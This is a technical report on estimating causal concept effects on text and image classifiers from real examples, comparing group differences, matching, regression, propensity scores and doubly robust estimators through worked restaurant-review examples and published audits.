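# Estimating concept effects on classifiers from real examples: matching, regression adjustment and causal proxy models

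## Concept effects on a classifier and the missing counterfactual text

A concept effect is how much a classifier's output would change if one human-understandable property of the input were different. Researchers in explainable AI estimate these effects to find out what a trained classifier responds to. For example, they may want to know whether a CV-screening model gives applicants lower scores because of their gender or only because of traits that correlate with gender in the data. The methods come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an action would change, often from data in which nobody took that action.

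Much of the work on text classifiers uses restaurant reviews. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a benchmark of reviews with human-made edits, gives a toy example: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The diner is positive about the food and ambiance, negative about the service, and doesn't mention noise. The review's rating is four stars out of five. The problem is to estimate what star rating a classifier would predict from the review's text if the waiter had been friendly.

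One way to estimate the concept's effect is to edit the review to read "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter" and compare the classifier's outputs for the two versions. But the edited review is a guess at what the diner would have written if the waiter had been friendly. Many people don't mention a waiter who did the job properly, so the diner might have written only "Excellent lobster and decor", or a longer review with a paragraph on dessert. We can't observe the true counterfactual text because the diner never had the friendly waiter.

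### The average effect and the individual effect

A *concept* is a property of an input that people can understand and that takes one of a few values. Service, for example, can be positive, negative or unknown, where unknown means that the text contains no opinion of it. The *explained model*, written f, is the classifier we want to explain. Its output f(x) for a text x is usually a list of probabilities, one for each star rating. The *counterfactual text* is what the same person would have written if one concept had taken another value and the rest of the situation had stayed the same.

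The average version of the effect got its name from Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, who worked with images. For a concept C that changes from c to c′, the causal concept effect is

CaCE(C, c → c′) = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ]

X is an input drawn from the process that generates inputs, and E is the average over such draws. The expression do(C = c′) means intervening to set C to c′, whatever value it would otherwise have had. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, describe this as breaking a variable's dependence on its own causes, so that the operator represents an action rather than an observation. Averaging over the reviews that happen to report good service is observation, whereas intervening means making service good in every restaurant,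 well run or badly run, before taking the average.

The difference in a classifier's average output between images with and without a concept can be far from the concept's causal effect (CaCE). Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, on images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. If the classes are equally large and the network is always right, its average output for "vertical" is 0.9 on green images and 0.1 on red ones. But when they recoloured the bars and changed nothing else, the predictions stayed the same, so the CaCE of colour was zero. TCAV, an explanation method based on directions in a network's internal representation, gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0.

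An average can also be a poor guide to a single case. With human edits in place of the true counterfactual texts, Abraham and colleagues found that moving service from negative to positive raised the rating predicted by BERT, a widely used language network that they had trained on reviews, by 1.42 stars on average. The lobster review cannot gain that much if the model already gives it four. They therefore put the weight on the individual causal concept effect:

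ICaCE(x, C → c′) = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u) ] − f(x)

Here u is the situation behind the text x, meaning the particular diner, restaurant and evening. The last term needs no average because x already exists, but the first term does because the same situation could lead to several differently worded reviews. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) also holds the sources of wording fixed, so each change has exactly one counterfactual text. This is possible because a language model writes the texts under recorded settings, and a human diner has no such settings to record.

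In practice everyone computes f(x′) − f(x), where x′ is an *approximate counterfactual*, a real or edited text that takes the place of the unobserved one. (A "counterfactual explanation" in explainable AI is usually something else, as Bjøru and colleagues warn: a similar input with a different prediction. A concept effect starts from the change in the concept, and the prediction may not move at all.)

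### From the dining experience to the prediction

Researchers define "the rest of the situation" precisely with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the graph for restaurant reviews, U is the situation, meaning everything about the diner and the evening. Arrows run from U to the four concepts of food, service, ambiance and noise, and from each concept to the text X. Another arrow runs to the text from V, which covers style, length and syntax. The last arrow runs from the text to the prediction f(X). In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) make the important assumption that U affects the text only through the concepts.

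Some of these arrows are much better known than others. As Goyal and colleagues point out for images, the researcher has direct access to the step from input to prediction, since f is a program that can be run at will. The step from concepts to text is a person writing a restaurant review, and the researcher has no such access to it. The reviewer's own star rating also belongs in the graph, separate from the predicted rating. Bjøru and colleagues insist on separating the prediction from the attribute it predicts, because the input always causes the prediction but rarely causes the attribute. Concept effects concern only the prediction, so even an inaccurate classifier has them.

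Which other concepts to hold fixed depends on the role each one plays. In the CV-screening data of Toker and colleagues, gender influences education and work experience, and all three shape the applicant's personal statement. If the target concept is education, a raw comparison of well-educated and poorly educated applicants mixes the effect of education with that of gender. Gender is a *confounder* because it influences both education and the rest of the statement, so the counterfactual text should keep it unchanged.

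If gender is the target instead, education is a *mediator* because it lies on the causal path from gender to the text. To estimate the total effect, education should be allowed to change with gender. Holding education fixed gives the direct effect, the part of gender's influence that does not pass through education. Both are legitimate quantities, and two estimates can disagree just because one researcher held the mediators fixed and another did not.

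In the restaurant graph no concept causes another, so that choice doesn't arise. But food and service are confounded because they share a cause, since a well-run restaurant tends to do both well. This opens a path from service back up to the situation, down to food, and through the text to the prediction. The path is called a back door because it leaves the target concept, service, through an arrow that points into it. *Back-door adjustment* closes the path by comparing only texts with the same value for food.

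Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Let f give five stars when food and service are both good, four when only the food is, three when only the service is, and two when neither is. Service is then worth exactly one star. Let half of all reviews report good food, but 80% of those with a friendly waiter and 20% of those with a rude one. The average output is 4.6 stars for friendly service and 2.4 for rude service, a raw gap of 2.2. Adjustment compares friendly with rude among the good-food reviews (5 against 4), does the same among the bad-food reviews (3 against 2), and weights the two gaps by how common each kind of food is overall. The answer is one star. In symbols, with S for service and Z for the confounders,

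E[ f(X) | do(S = s) ] = Σ P(z) · E[ f(X) | S = s, Z = z ]

where the sum runs over every combination z of confounder values.

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) trace each path through the graph and find that food, ambiance and noise should be held fixed when estimating the effect of service. The reviewer's star rating has to be left out because it is a collider, a common effect of food and service. Among four-star reviews, a rude waiter tends to go with better food, so comparing reviews within that group introduces a link between food and service that the adjustment was meant to remove.

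All of this needs a label for every confounder. Goyal and colleagues considered standard adjustment unsafe for natural images because nobody can list everything that ties a concept to the rest of a picture. Four concept labels may be too few for a restaurant review, too. A diner in a bad mood may complain about the waiter and also write sourly about the whole evening. If the mood affects the text in ways the four concepts don't capture, adjustment won't remove the resulting bias from the estimate.

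### A missing input

In a drug trial each patient either takes the drug or does not, and the doctor never observes the other outcome. This is the fundamental problem of causal inference. Wu and colleagues point out that explanation methods face a version of it even though a neural network is deterministic and open to full inspection. Researchers can run f on any text and observe its prediction, but they don't have the counterfactual text to run it on.

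The estimate f(x′) − f(x) involves no guesswork about f, so any error must come from x′ differing from the true counterfactual text in a way that affects the prediction. Good approximate counterfactuals can also be reused for any number of classifiers because, as Gat and colleagues note, the texts do not depend on the model being explained.

One of three ways to fill the gap is to write a new text. Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to edit reviews, and Gat and colleagues prompted a large language model to change one concept and leave the confounders alone. A written text can stay very close to the original, keeping details such as the lobster. But human editing is expensive, and a language model adds delay and cost to every explanation. Both methods also invent what the reviewer would have written after a different evening. Toker and colleagues stress that even the human edits only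 approximate an effect that nobody has observed.

Another approach is to alter the explained model's internal representation of the text instead of the text itself. Concept erasure, for example, removes the directions in a network's activations that encode a concept, and the researcher compares the predictions before and after. This requires access to the model's internals, and it has a clear meaning only where a concept can be absent. Toker and colleagues, for instance, applied an erasure method to medical symptoms but not to concepts such as gender or occupation, where a change replaces one definite value with another. Altering the representation may also change more than the intended concept. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) reports that knowledge editing and linear steering, two techniques for changing a language model's internals, often cause unintended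 shifts in the meaning of the text it generates. Those experiments tested models that generate text, so they only suggest a possible risk for classifiers.

The remaining approach, and the subject of this report, is to use real examples. A pool of reviews may contain one with good food, good ambiance, friendly service and no mention of noise. Gat and colleagues offer "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service" as a match for the lobster review, and nobody had to invent it. The drawback is that the match describes pizza instead of lobster, on another evening, in another person's words.

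Matching is the most direct of three ways to use real examples. The second is to fit a regression that predicts the classifier's output from the concept labels alone, then switch one label and compute the change in the prediction. The third is to train a second network on pairs of matched reviews to predict what the classifier would output for the counterfactual text. Neither the regression nor the second network needs a text generator at explanation time.

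### Scoring an estimate

To check estimates, a benchmark pairs each text with a counterfactual version produced by a human editor or a simulation. The *reference effect* is the difference between f's outputs on the two texts. The estimator receives the original text and the intended change, but not the benchmark's counterfactual, and returns its own estimate of the effect. The *error distance* is the gap between this estimate and the reference effect, and lower is better.

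Suppose the explained model gives these probabilities (invented, like the star ratings above) for the lobster review, its edited version and the pizza review:

| Text | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster, rude waiter | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Lobster, friendly waiter (benchmark) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Pizza, good service (match) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

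Subtracting the first row from the second gives the reference effect, r = (0, 0, 0, −0.4, 0.4). Subtracting it from the third gives the estimate, e = (0, 0, −0.2, 0, 0.2). The length, or norm, of r is about 0.57 and that of e about 0.28. Abraham and colleagues compare such vectors in three ways:

- L2 distance is the length of r − e, here √(0.2² + 0.4² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.49. It responds to errors of direction and of size.
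- Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, here 1 − 0.08/0.16 = 0.5. It registers direction and ignores size.
- Norm difference is the gap between the two lengths, here about 0.28. It registers size and ignores direction.

Both effects raise the expected rating by 0.4 stars, so the estimate would have scored as perfect on that number alone. The vectors show that the match's extra probability for five stars came from the wrong ratings.

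The three distances can disagree about which of two estimates is better. Doubling e reduces the norm difference to zero, leaves the cosine distance at 0.5, and raises the L2 distance to 0.57. Toker and colleagues report the mean of the three distances, along with order-faithfulness, which measures whether a method ranks concept changes in the same order as their true effects. The doubled estimate has a better mean distance than e (0.36 versus 0.42) but a worse L2 distance.

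## Group differences, matching and regression: the first estimators from observed data

The cheapest estimate from real examples doesn't look for a counterfactual text at all. It averages the classifier's output over the examples that have the new concept value, averages it over those that have the old one, and subtracts:

CONEXP(C, c → c′) = E[ f(X) | C = c′ ] − E[ f(X) | C = c ]

CONEXP, short for conditional expectation, is the CaCE formula without the do-operators. Goyal and colleagues named it and used it as the non-causal comparison in their experiments. Abraham and colleagues adapted it to text, where it gives the same estimate for every review that undergoes a given change, whatever else the review contains.

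An invented corpus of 100 reviews is enough to compare the estimators. The reviews differ only in food and service, and the model's output depends on nothing else.

| Food | Service | Number of reviews | Model output (stars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 40 | 4.5 |
| good | poor | 10 | 3.5 |
| poor | good | 10 | 2.5 |
| poor | poor | 40 | 1.5 |

The good-food reviews average 4.3 stars and the poor-food reviews 1.7, so CONEXP estimates the effect of food as 2.6 stars. But among reviews with the same service, good food adds exactly 2.0 stars. The extra 0.6 comes from good service, which adds one star and appears in 80% of the good-food reviews but only 20% of the poor-food reviews.

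### How far the group difference missed

Goyal and colleagues could measure this error because they built most of their images themselves and could change the concept in each one. Besides the coloured bars, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers and trained a network to tell the two rooms apart. They also trained networks to sort celebrity portraits into men and women, with blonde hair as the concept. They couldn't recreate a real portrait with different hair, so they approximated the true effect using StarGAN, a network that edits hair colour realistically. In each setting they varied how strongly the concept correlated with the class.

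| Images and concept | Share with the concept in each class | True effect (StarGAN for faces) | CONEXP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red | 60% / 40% | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Bars, red | 99% / 1% | 0.585 | 1.000 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.49 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.841 |
| Faces, blonde hair | 60% / 40% | 0.049 | 0.152 |
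| Faces, blonde hair | 99% / 50% | 0.176 | 0.376 |
| Faces, blonde hair | 99% / 1% | 0.523 | 0.752 |

CONEXP is too high in every row. Its relative error is largest when the true effect is small. Its estimate is three times the true value for the weakest effect of blonde hair, but only about a fifth too high for the strongest effect of the pasted object. It would therefore be most misleading to an auditor who wanted to know whether a concept matters at all. CONEXP did rank the classifiers in nearly the right order within each kind of image, but comparing one concept across several classifiers is easier than ranking several entangled concepts within one classifier.

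Goyal and colleagues generated counterfactual images, but they also gave the back-door formula and said that controlling for some confounders is usually better than controlling for none. Matching and regression are two ways to control for confounders using real examples.

### Exact matches

Exact matching gives each example x a partner x_j from the candidate set, the pool of real examples. The partner must have the new value of the target concept and the same value of every confounder:

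estimated effect = f(x_j) − f(x), where C_j = c′ and Z_j = Z

In the corpus, matching pairs a review that praises both food and service with one that reports poor food and good service. The estimated effect of making the first review's food poor is 2.5 − 4.5 = −2.0. Every other review also differs from its partner by two stars, in one direction or the other, so the average effect of good food is 2.0. Unlike CONEXP, matching gives a separate estimate for each review.

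The forty reviews that praise both have only ten possible partners. If each partner can be used only once, thirty of the forty get no estimate. If partners can be reused, all forty get one, but each partner is used four times, so a single odd review affects four estimates. In *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, a review of the statistical literature, Stuart (2010) recommends counting how often each example is used as a match. She also insists on choosing matches without looking at the outcomes, which for a classifier are its outputs. Otherwise a researcher could keep trying new matches until the effect came out as hoped.

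Exact matches quickly become scarce as concepts are added. Three confounders with three values each make 27 combinations, and ten make 59,049. Stuart cites a 1947 study with groups of 671 and 523 people that found only 23 pairs matching on six categorical variables. Discarding unmatched examples can cause more bias than accepting slightly imperfect matches, because the few examples with exact matches may be unusual.

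### Nearest neighbours and propensity scores

Nearest-neighbour matching takes the closest available partner instead of insisting on an identical one. A common measure of closeness is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(i, j) = (z_i − z_j)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z_i − z_j)

where z_i lists the confounder values of example i and Σ is their covariance matrix. Dividing by Σ puts the confounders on a common scale and avoids counting the same difference twice when two of them move together. According to Stuart the distance works well with fewer than about eight confounders and less well when they are far from normally distributed, which is bad news for concept labels with three values.

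The researcher must also choose how many neighbours to use. Averaging several makes the estimate less noisy, but the second and third neighbours are further away than the first. A caliper, which is a maximum permitted distance, rules out the worst matches but leaves some examples unmatched.

Propensity-score matching shrinks all the confounders to one number, the probability that an example has the concept given its confounders:

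e(z) = P(C = 1 | Z = z)

In the corpus, the propensity score for good food is 0.8 when service is good and 0.2 when it is poor. Examples with the same score have, on average, the same mix of confounders whether or not they have the concept, so researchers can match on the score alone. They usually estimate it with logistic regression. They can also use the score, e(z), to weight the reviews, counting each good-food review 1/e(z) times and each poor-food review 1/(1 − e(z)) times. The weighted averages are 4.0 and 2.0 stars, and the difference between them is again the true effect.

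Propensity scores suit average effects better than individual ones. Suppose reviews with good service in a noisy room and reviews with poor service in a quiet room both have a score of 0.5. The method may pair one kind with the other. Over many pairs, the differences in service and noise cancel out, but the estimate for any single review includes them. Stuart notes more generally that matching on the score balances groups but doesn't guarantee well-matched pairs.

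All these methods need overlap, meaning that the score is never 0 or 1. If every review with good service also had good food, no real example could show what the model does with poor food and good service.

### Two audits with matched photographs

*Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding* (Singh, Balakrishnan and Perona, 2021) uses matched photographs to test face-recognition systems for gender bias. The photographs come from CelebA-HQ, which contains 30,000 images of 6,216 celebrities. The men in it are on average older and darker-skinned than the women, so a raw comparison of the sexes would mix the effect of gender with those of age and skin colour. Editing a man's face into a woman's would not work either, because the edit can change who the person appears to be, and the system's task is to recognise the person.

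To match photographs without a label for every attribute, the study measured the distance between the internal codes from which StyleGAN2, an image generator, could reproduce them. The comparison itself used only real photographs. Nearest-neighbour matching produced 500 images in each group, with two photographs of each celebrity, and considerably reduced the gaps in age, race and smiling. Makeup stayed unbalanced because hardly any of the men wore it.

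A recognition model should place two photographs of the same person close together. All three models tested placed them further apart for women than for men, and the gap was larger in the matched set than in the full collection. Confounding had apparently made the bias look smaller in the full collection. But the matches also tend to agree on hair length, which gender influences, so the matched comparison holds some mediators fixed and is closer to a direct effect of perceived gender than to a total one.

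Singh and colleagues also tried propensity scores. Their logistic regression identified perceived gender from the codes with 98.1% accuracy, which they took as a sign that the scores were suitable for matching. Such high accuracy is also a sign of poor overlap, because if nearly every man scores close to 1 and nearly every woman close to 0, few men and women have similar scores. The method found only 605 pairs, which come from the unusual faces with scores in between.

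*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) uses matched images for a different purpose, to build control models for testing an audit. The audit edits skin images with a generative model, and each control is meant to respond to one known feature. The control for a blue-whitish veil failed. Editing blood vessels or pigmentation moved its output by 4.9 logits (units of log-odds) each, while editing the veil moved it by only 1.2. The researchers attributed the failure to confounding in the images that defined the control. For new controls, they paired images with high and low values of a feature, matching exactly on the melanoma label and by nearest neighbour on six other features. All 16 new controls passed, but they covered four features that did not include the veil, so it is not known whether matching would have fixed the veil control.

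### Regression on concept labels

A regression estimates the effect from a formula fitted to all the examples at once. For the corpus, an additive regression gives

f(x) ≈ 1.5 + 2.0 F + 1.0 S

where F and S are 1 for good food and good service and 0 for poor. The coefficient of F is the estimated effect, the same 2.0 that matching found. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, gives two conditions for this reading: the labels include every confounder, and the formula is right. In a logistic regression the coefficient is not the effect. The researcher has to predict the output twice, with the label switched in between, and subtract.

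Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, call the general procedure the S-Learner, with S for "single". One model μ̂ learns to predict the outcome from the target label and the confounders together. The estimate is

S-Learner(c → c′; z) = μ̂(c′, z) − μ̂(c, z)

Any supervised learning method can produce μ̂. Epidemiologists had used the idea since the 1980s under the name g-computation, as *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) recounts. Abraham and colleagues applied it to text classifiers, using logistic regression for μ̂.

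*Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) warns that the single model can overlook the target label because it treats the label like any other input. For example, a decision tree that never splits on food gives an estimated effect of exactly zero. The T-Learner avoids this by fitting one model to the examples with the concept and another to those without, then subtracting their predictions. But each model then has less data. Künzel and colleagues give an example with only ten cases in one group and a true effect that is the same for everyone. Ten cases can support only a straight line, while the larger group supports a curve with jumps, so the estimated effect has jumps even though the true effect is constant. In their simulations, no learner was best in every setting.

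Both learners see a review only through its labels, which limits how well they can do on a single text. Künzel and colleagues split the expected squared error at a given z into two parts:

E[ (D − τ̂)² ] = E[ (D − τ(z))² ] + E[ (τ(z) − τ̂)² ]

D is the individual effect, τ(z) is the average effect among examples with confounders z, and τ̂ is the estimate. The first part is the variation in D among reviews that share the same labels, and no estimator that uses only labels can reduce it. More data or a better regression can reduce the second part.

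### Missing interactions and empty cells

When there is one discrete confounder and every cell has its own average, matching within cells, regression, weighting and the doubly robust estimator described below all give the same estimate. They differ when a formula replaces the cell averages or a cell has too few examples.

Suppose poor service spoils good food, so that the model gives the good-food, poor-service reviews 2.5 stars instead of 3.5. Good food then adds 2.0 stars when service is good and 1.0 when it is poor, an average of 1.5 over the corpus. Exact matching recovers both effects. An additive regression estimates an effect of 1.5 stars for every review, which is correct on average but off by half a star for each one.

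The additive regression gets even the average right only because the corpus is symmetrical. If 45 of the 50 good-service reviews had good food, against 25 of the 50 poor-service ones, the average effect over all reviews would still be 1.5 and matching would still find it, but the additive regression would give 1.26. Least squares gives more weight to the poor-service reviews, where food is evenly split and its effect can be estimated most precisely. Adding the product F × S to the formula solves the problem, but the researcher has to know to include it.

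Stuart's rule of thumb is that regression adjustment can be trusted only when the groups' averages on each confounder differ by less than 0.25 standard deviations, using the standard deviation in the group that has the concept. In the original corpus, the difference in service is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the groups differ by 1.5 standard deviations, six times the limit. The additive regression succeeded there only because the invented outputs are additive.

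Regression has the advantage when a cell is empty. If we delete the ten reviews with poor food and good service, keeping the original outputs for the rest, exact matching has no partner for the forty reviews that praise both. It can estimate the effect of food only under poor service, for 50 of the remaining 90 reviews. The additive regression can still fit its three coefficients from the three remaining cells. It predicts 2.5 stars for the missing cell and gives the correct effect of 2.0 stars for every review.

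The regression would give 2.0 whatever the truth was. If the model would have given such reviews 3.0 stars, the effect of food under good service would be 1.5, but the regression would still fit the remaining data perfectly. Exact matching would at least have shown that the comparison was missing.

The textbook has a real example of how much this can matter. In a randomised trial, a job-training programme raised participants' earnings by $1,794. Comparing the participants with people outside the trial instead gives a raw difference of −$8,506. An additive regression gives $1,068, and one with interactions gives −$4,266 with a standard error of $3,212. Matching each participant to one person, with the regression correction described next, gives $1,748. The more flexible regression did worse than the simple one, so adding interactions does not guarantee a better estimate when the groups barely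 overlap. However, this is only one data set, and hundreds of papers have reused it.

### Combining matches with regression

Matching and regression work best together, as Stuart stresses. Bias-corrected matching starts from an imperfect partner and uses a regression to adjust for the confounders on which the two examples differ. The predicted counterfactual output for example i with partner j is

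f(x_j) + μ̂(c′, z_i) − μ̂(c′, z_j)

In the corpus with the empty cell, the nearest poor-food partner for a review that praises both food and service also has poor service, and scores 1.5. The uncorrected difference of 3.0 stars therefore mixes the effects of food and service. The additive regression estimates that good service adds one star, so the corrected counterfactual output is 2.5 and the estimated effect of food is back to 2.0. The regression predicts only the difference between the two examples, and the correction is zero when the partner is an exact match.

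A doubly robust estimator combines a regression with propensity scores. For the average output if every review had the concept, it computes

(1/n) Σ [ μ̂(1, z_i) + (C_i / ê(z_i)) · ( f(x_i) − μ̂(1, z_i) ) ]

where C_i is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the rest, and ê is the estimated propensity score. A mirror-image formula gives the average without the concept, and the effect is the difference between the two. The first term is the regression's prediction. The second takes the regression's errors on real examples and weights them so that they represent the whole corpus.

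The estimator needs only one of its two models, the regression or the propensity scores, to be correct. Suppose the regression ignores service and predicts 4.3 stars for all good food and 1.7 for all poor food. With the correct scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the error term lowers the first average by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.3, which gives the correct averages of 4.0 and 2.0. If instead the regression is right and the scores are wrong, the errors are all zero, so the wrong weights don't affect the estimate.

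When both models are wrong, their errors multiply, and the doubly robust estimator can be worse than regression alone. In the textbook's simulations, it had almost no bias as long as one model was right. With both wrong, its average bias was 0.16, compared with −0.08 for plain regression.

*Estimation based on nearest neighbor matching* (2021) proves that bias-corrected matching is doubly robust if the number of matches per example grows at a suitable rate with the sample size. This is because counting how often an example serves as a match is a way of estimating its propensity score. In the full corpus, each review with poor food and good service counts five times, once for itself and once for each of the four reviews it is matched to. Its propensity weight is also five (1/0.2).

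Double robustness applies only to average effects. The weighted errors come from other reviews and correct the average, so they cannot correct the estimate for the lobster review. For a single review, bias-corrected matching still depends on how close the matched partner is and on whether the regression correctly adjusts for the remaining difference.

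## How imperfect matches bias the estimate

A matched review differs from the true counterfactual text in many ways, but most of these differences have little effect on an average over many pairs. One match may describe pizza instead of lobster, and another may use more exclamation marks. If such differences raise the model's output as much as they lower it overall, they only add noise. For example, if they typically move the output by half a star, the average over 100 independent pairs will be off by about 0.05 stars, and the average over 10,000 pairs by about 0.005. Bias comes from differences that tend to move the output in the same direction, and adding pairs does not reduce it.

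When every feature adds a fixed amount to the output, the bias from one badly matched feature is a product:

bias = (stars the feature adds) × (difference in its share between the matched groups)

In the corpus of 100 invented reviews, the bias from service is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 stars, which is how much the raw comparison overstated the effect of food. Exact matching on service reduces the second factor to zero, but only if the service labels are right.

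### Wrong concept labels

Labelling thousands of reviews by hand is expensive, so researchers may use a second classifier to predict the labels. Let this predictor misread service in 10% of reviews, whatever the food was like. Of the 40 reviews with good food and good service, it labels 36 correctly and 4 as poor service. Of the 10 with good food and poor service, it labels 9 correctly and 1 as good service. The same arithmetic for the poor-food reviews gives four groups:

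| Food | Predicted service | Truly good service | Truly poor service | Share truly good | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 36 | 1 | 0.97 | 4.47 |
| poor | good | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 2.19 |
| good | poor | 4 | 9 | 0.31 | 3.81 |
| poor | poor | 1 | 36 | 0.03 | 1.53 |

Matching compares the first row with the second and the third with the fourth. In both comparisons the share of good service still differs by 0.28, so the estimated effect of food is 2.28 stars instead of 2.0. Although the predictor is wrong only 10% of the time, nearly half of the original bias remains. The errors matter most where the true label is rare. In the "good service" group, 4 of the 13 poor-food reviews are misclassified. The bias would be 0.16 with an error rate of 5% and 0.44 with an error rate of 20%.

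Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018), in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, warn against treating a text classifier's labels as the truth, and they show how to correct for its errors. In their main example the mislabelled variable is the treatment (whether a hospital patient smokes, as inferred from discharge notes), but the idea carries over to a confounder. If the researcher knows the error rates from a hand-labelled sample, the true group sizes follow from the observed ones. The predictor found good service in 37 of the 50 good-food reviews. With g for the true number,

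0.9 g + 0.1 (50 − g) = 37, so g = 40

The outputs can be unmixed the same way. The 37 reviews have a combined output of 165.5 stars and the other 13 have 49.5. With G and P for the true totals under good and poor service,

0.9 G + 0.1 P = 165.5 and 0.1 G + 0.9 P = 49.5, so G = 180 and P = 35

That is 4.5 stars for each of the 40 reviews and 3.5 for each of the 10, as in the original corpus. Repeating the calculation for the poor-food reviews brings the effect of food back to 2.0. Wood-Doughty and colleagues tested their version on simulated data and Yelp reviews, and it gave better estimates than methods that ignored the errors.

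The correction works less well as the predictor gets closer to guessing, because solving the two equations requires dividing by 1 minus twice the error rate (0.8 here), which approaches zero. When Wood-Doughty and colleagues tried to predict the treatment without using the text, the errors were so frequent that the equations had no unique solution.

The predictor and the explained model use the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. Both may treat sarcastic praise for the waiter as sincere, for example. If the explained model misreads exactly the same reviews as the predictor, it responds to service as the predictor labels it. Matching on the predicted labels then gives the correct 2.0 without any correction, and the calculation above would wrongly lower the estimate to 1.58. The full formula of Wood-Doughty and colleagues avoids this by using separate error rates for each combination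 of confounder and outcome, which requires more hand-labelled texts. Both corrections work on group totals, so neither can identify which reviews are mislabelled.

### Features that nobody labelled

Even if all the labels were correct, they would leave out things such as length, style and strength of feeling. Suppose a gushing tone adds half a star and, among reviews with the same service, 70% of good-food reviews and 30% of poor-food reviews have that tone. If this difference arises because cheerful diners are both easier to please with food and more likely to gush, it biases the estimate by 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2 stars. If the good food made the diners gush, those 0.2 stars are part of food's total effect and should stay in the estimate. The texts look the same in both cases, so deciding which one applies requires an assumption about the causes.

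One response is to match on the text itself and hope that similar texts agree on the unlabelled features. *Matching with Text Data* (2018) explains that ordinary matching methods struggle with text because two long documents never match exactly, and documents with equal propensity scores can have little in common. The study divides text matching into two choices, how to represent a document as numbers and how to measure the distance between representations, and evaluates more than 100 combinations. Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen, in *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, reduce each document to a short summary, then match on its topics and on the estimated probability that a document with such content receives the treatment. They use both because matching on topics alone could miss a few words that matter a great deal for the treatment, and matching on the probability alone would pair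 documents about different subjects.

Neither kind of similarity is guaranteed to capture the missing confounder. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) considers a confounder that is visible only through the text. Matching on a propensity score estimated from the text is then biased in general, because the method requires the true score, which depends on the confounder itself. Matching on topics relies on the intuition that people with similar texts probably have the same value of the confounder.

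*Causal Matching with Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Kennard and colleagues, 2023) compares review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference that showed reviewers the authors' names in 2017 and hid them in 2018. Average scores were 0.25 points lower in 2018, on a ten-point scale, but the mix of topics had also changed. The study matched the 490 papers from 2017 to the 910 from 2018 using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computed from each paper's title and abstract. Each paper could have up to ten matches.

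| Method | Estimated change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.11 |
| Propensity scores from the embeddings | −0.26 | −0.38 to −0.14 |
| Nearest embeddings | −0.17 | −0.29 to −0.05 |

Comparing papers within propensity-score groups was almost the same as comparing the two years, because about 95% of the papers had scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and landed in the same group. Three of the researchers also picked the most similar match for 100 papers from 2017, without knowing which method had produced each candidate. They chose the embedding match 70% of the time, the propensity match 17% and a random paper 13%.

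That is good evidence that embeddings find papers on the same subject, but weaker evidence that −0.17 is closer to the true value, which nobody knows. The judges saw only titles, and Zhang and colleagues concede that the embeddings may not capture a paper's quality or the novelty of its ideas, both of which affect scores. With restaurant reviews, matching on embeddings might similarly pair two Italian restaurants without accounting for how annoyed each diner was.

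### The distance to the nearest neighbour

Even if a researcher has measured every confounder, the nearest partner may not be very near. Abadie and Imbens (2004), in *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, worked out how much this matters. They split the error of a matching estimate into three parts:

estimate − true average effect = (sampling of examples) + (noise in outcomes) + (matching bias)

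The first part arises because the sampled examples may have a slightly different average effect from the population. The second comes from influences on the outcome other than the treatment and the confounders. Both average to zero over repeated samples and shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. The third part is zero when all matches are exact. Otherwise it depends on the distance between matched examples, which shrinks more slowly as N grows when there are more variables to match on.

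The reason is geometric. If N points are scattered evenly in a cube with k dimensions, the number within distance d of a given point is roughly N × dᵏ. For that number to be about one, d has to be about N^(−1/k). Abadie and Imbens prove that the matching bias in a given sample is of this order at most. Multiplying the number of examples by 100 then has the following effect:

| Continuous variables matched on | Noise shrinks by a factor of | Distance to nearest match shrinks by a factor of |
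|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 768 | 10 | 1.006 |

With one variable the bias soon becomes negligible next to the noise, but with ten it can easily be larger than the noise in a big sample, and confidence intervals that ignore it will be narrow and centred on the wrong value. The last row uses a common size for text embeddings. It probably exaggerates the problem, since real texts occupy only a small part of the embedding space and the theorem assumes that the data fill all of it. Concept labels with three values don't affect the rate, because a large enough pool contains exact matches for them, but in a small pool they cause the same kind of bias.

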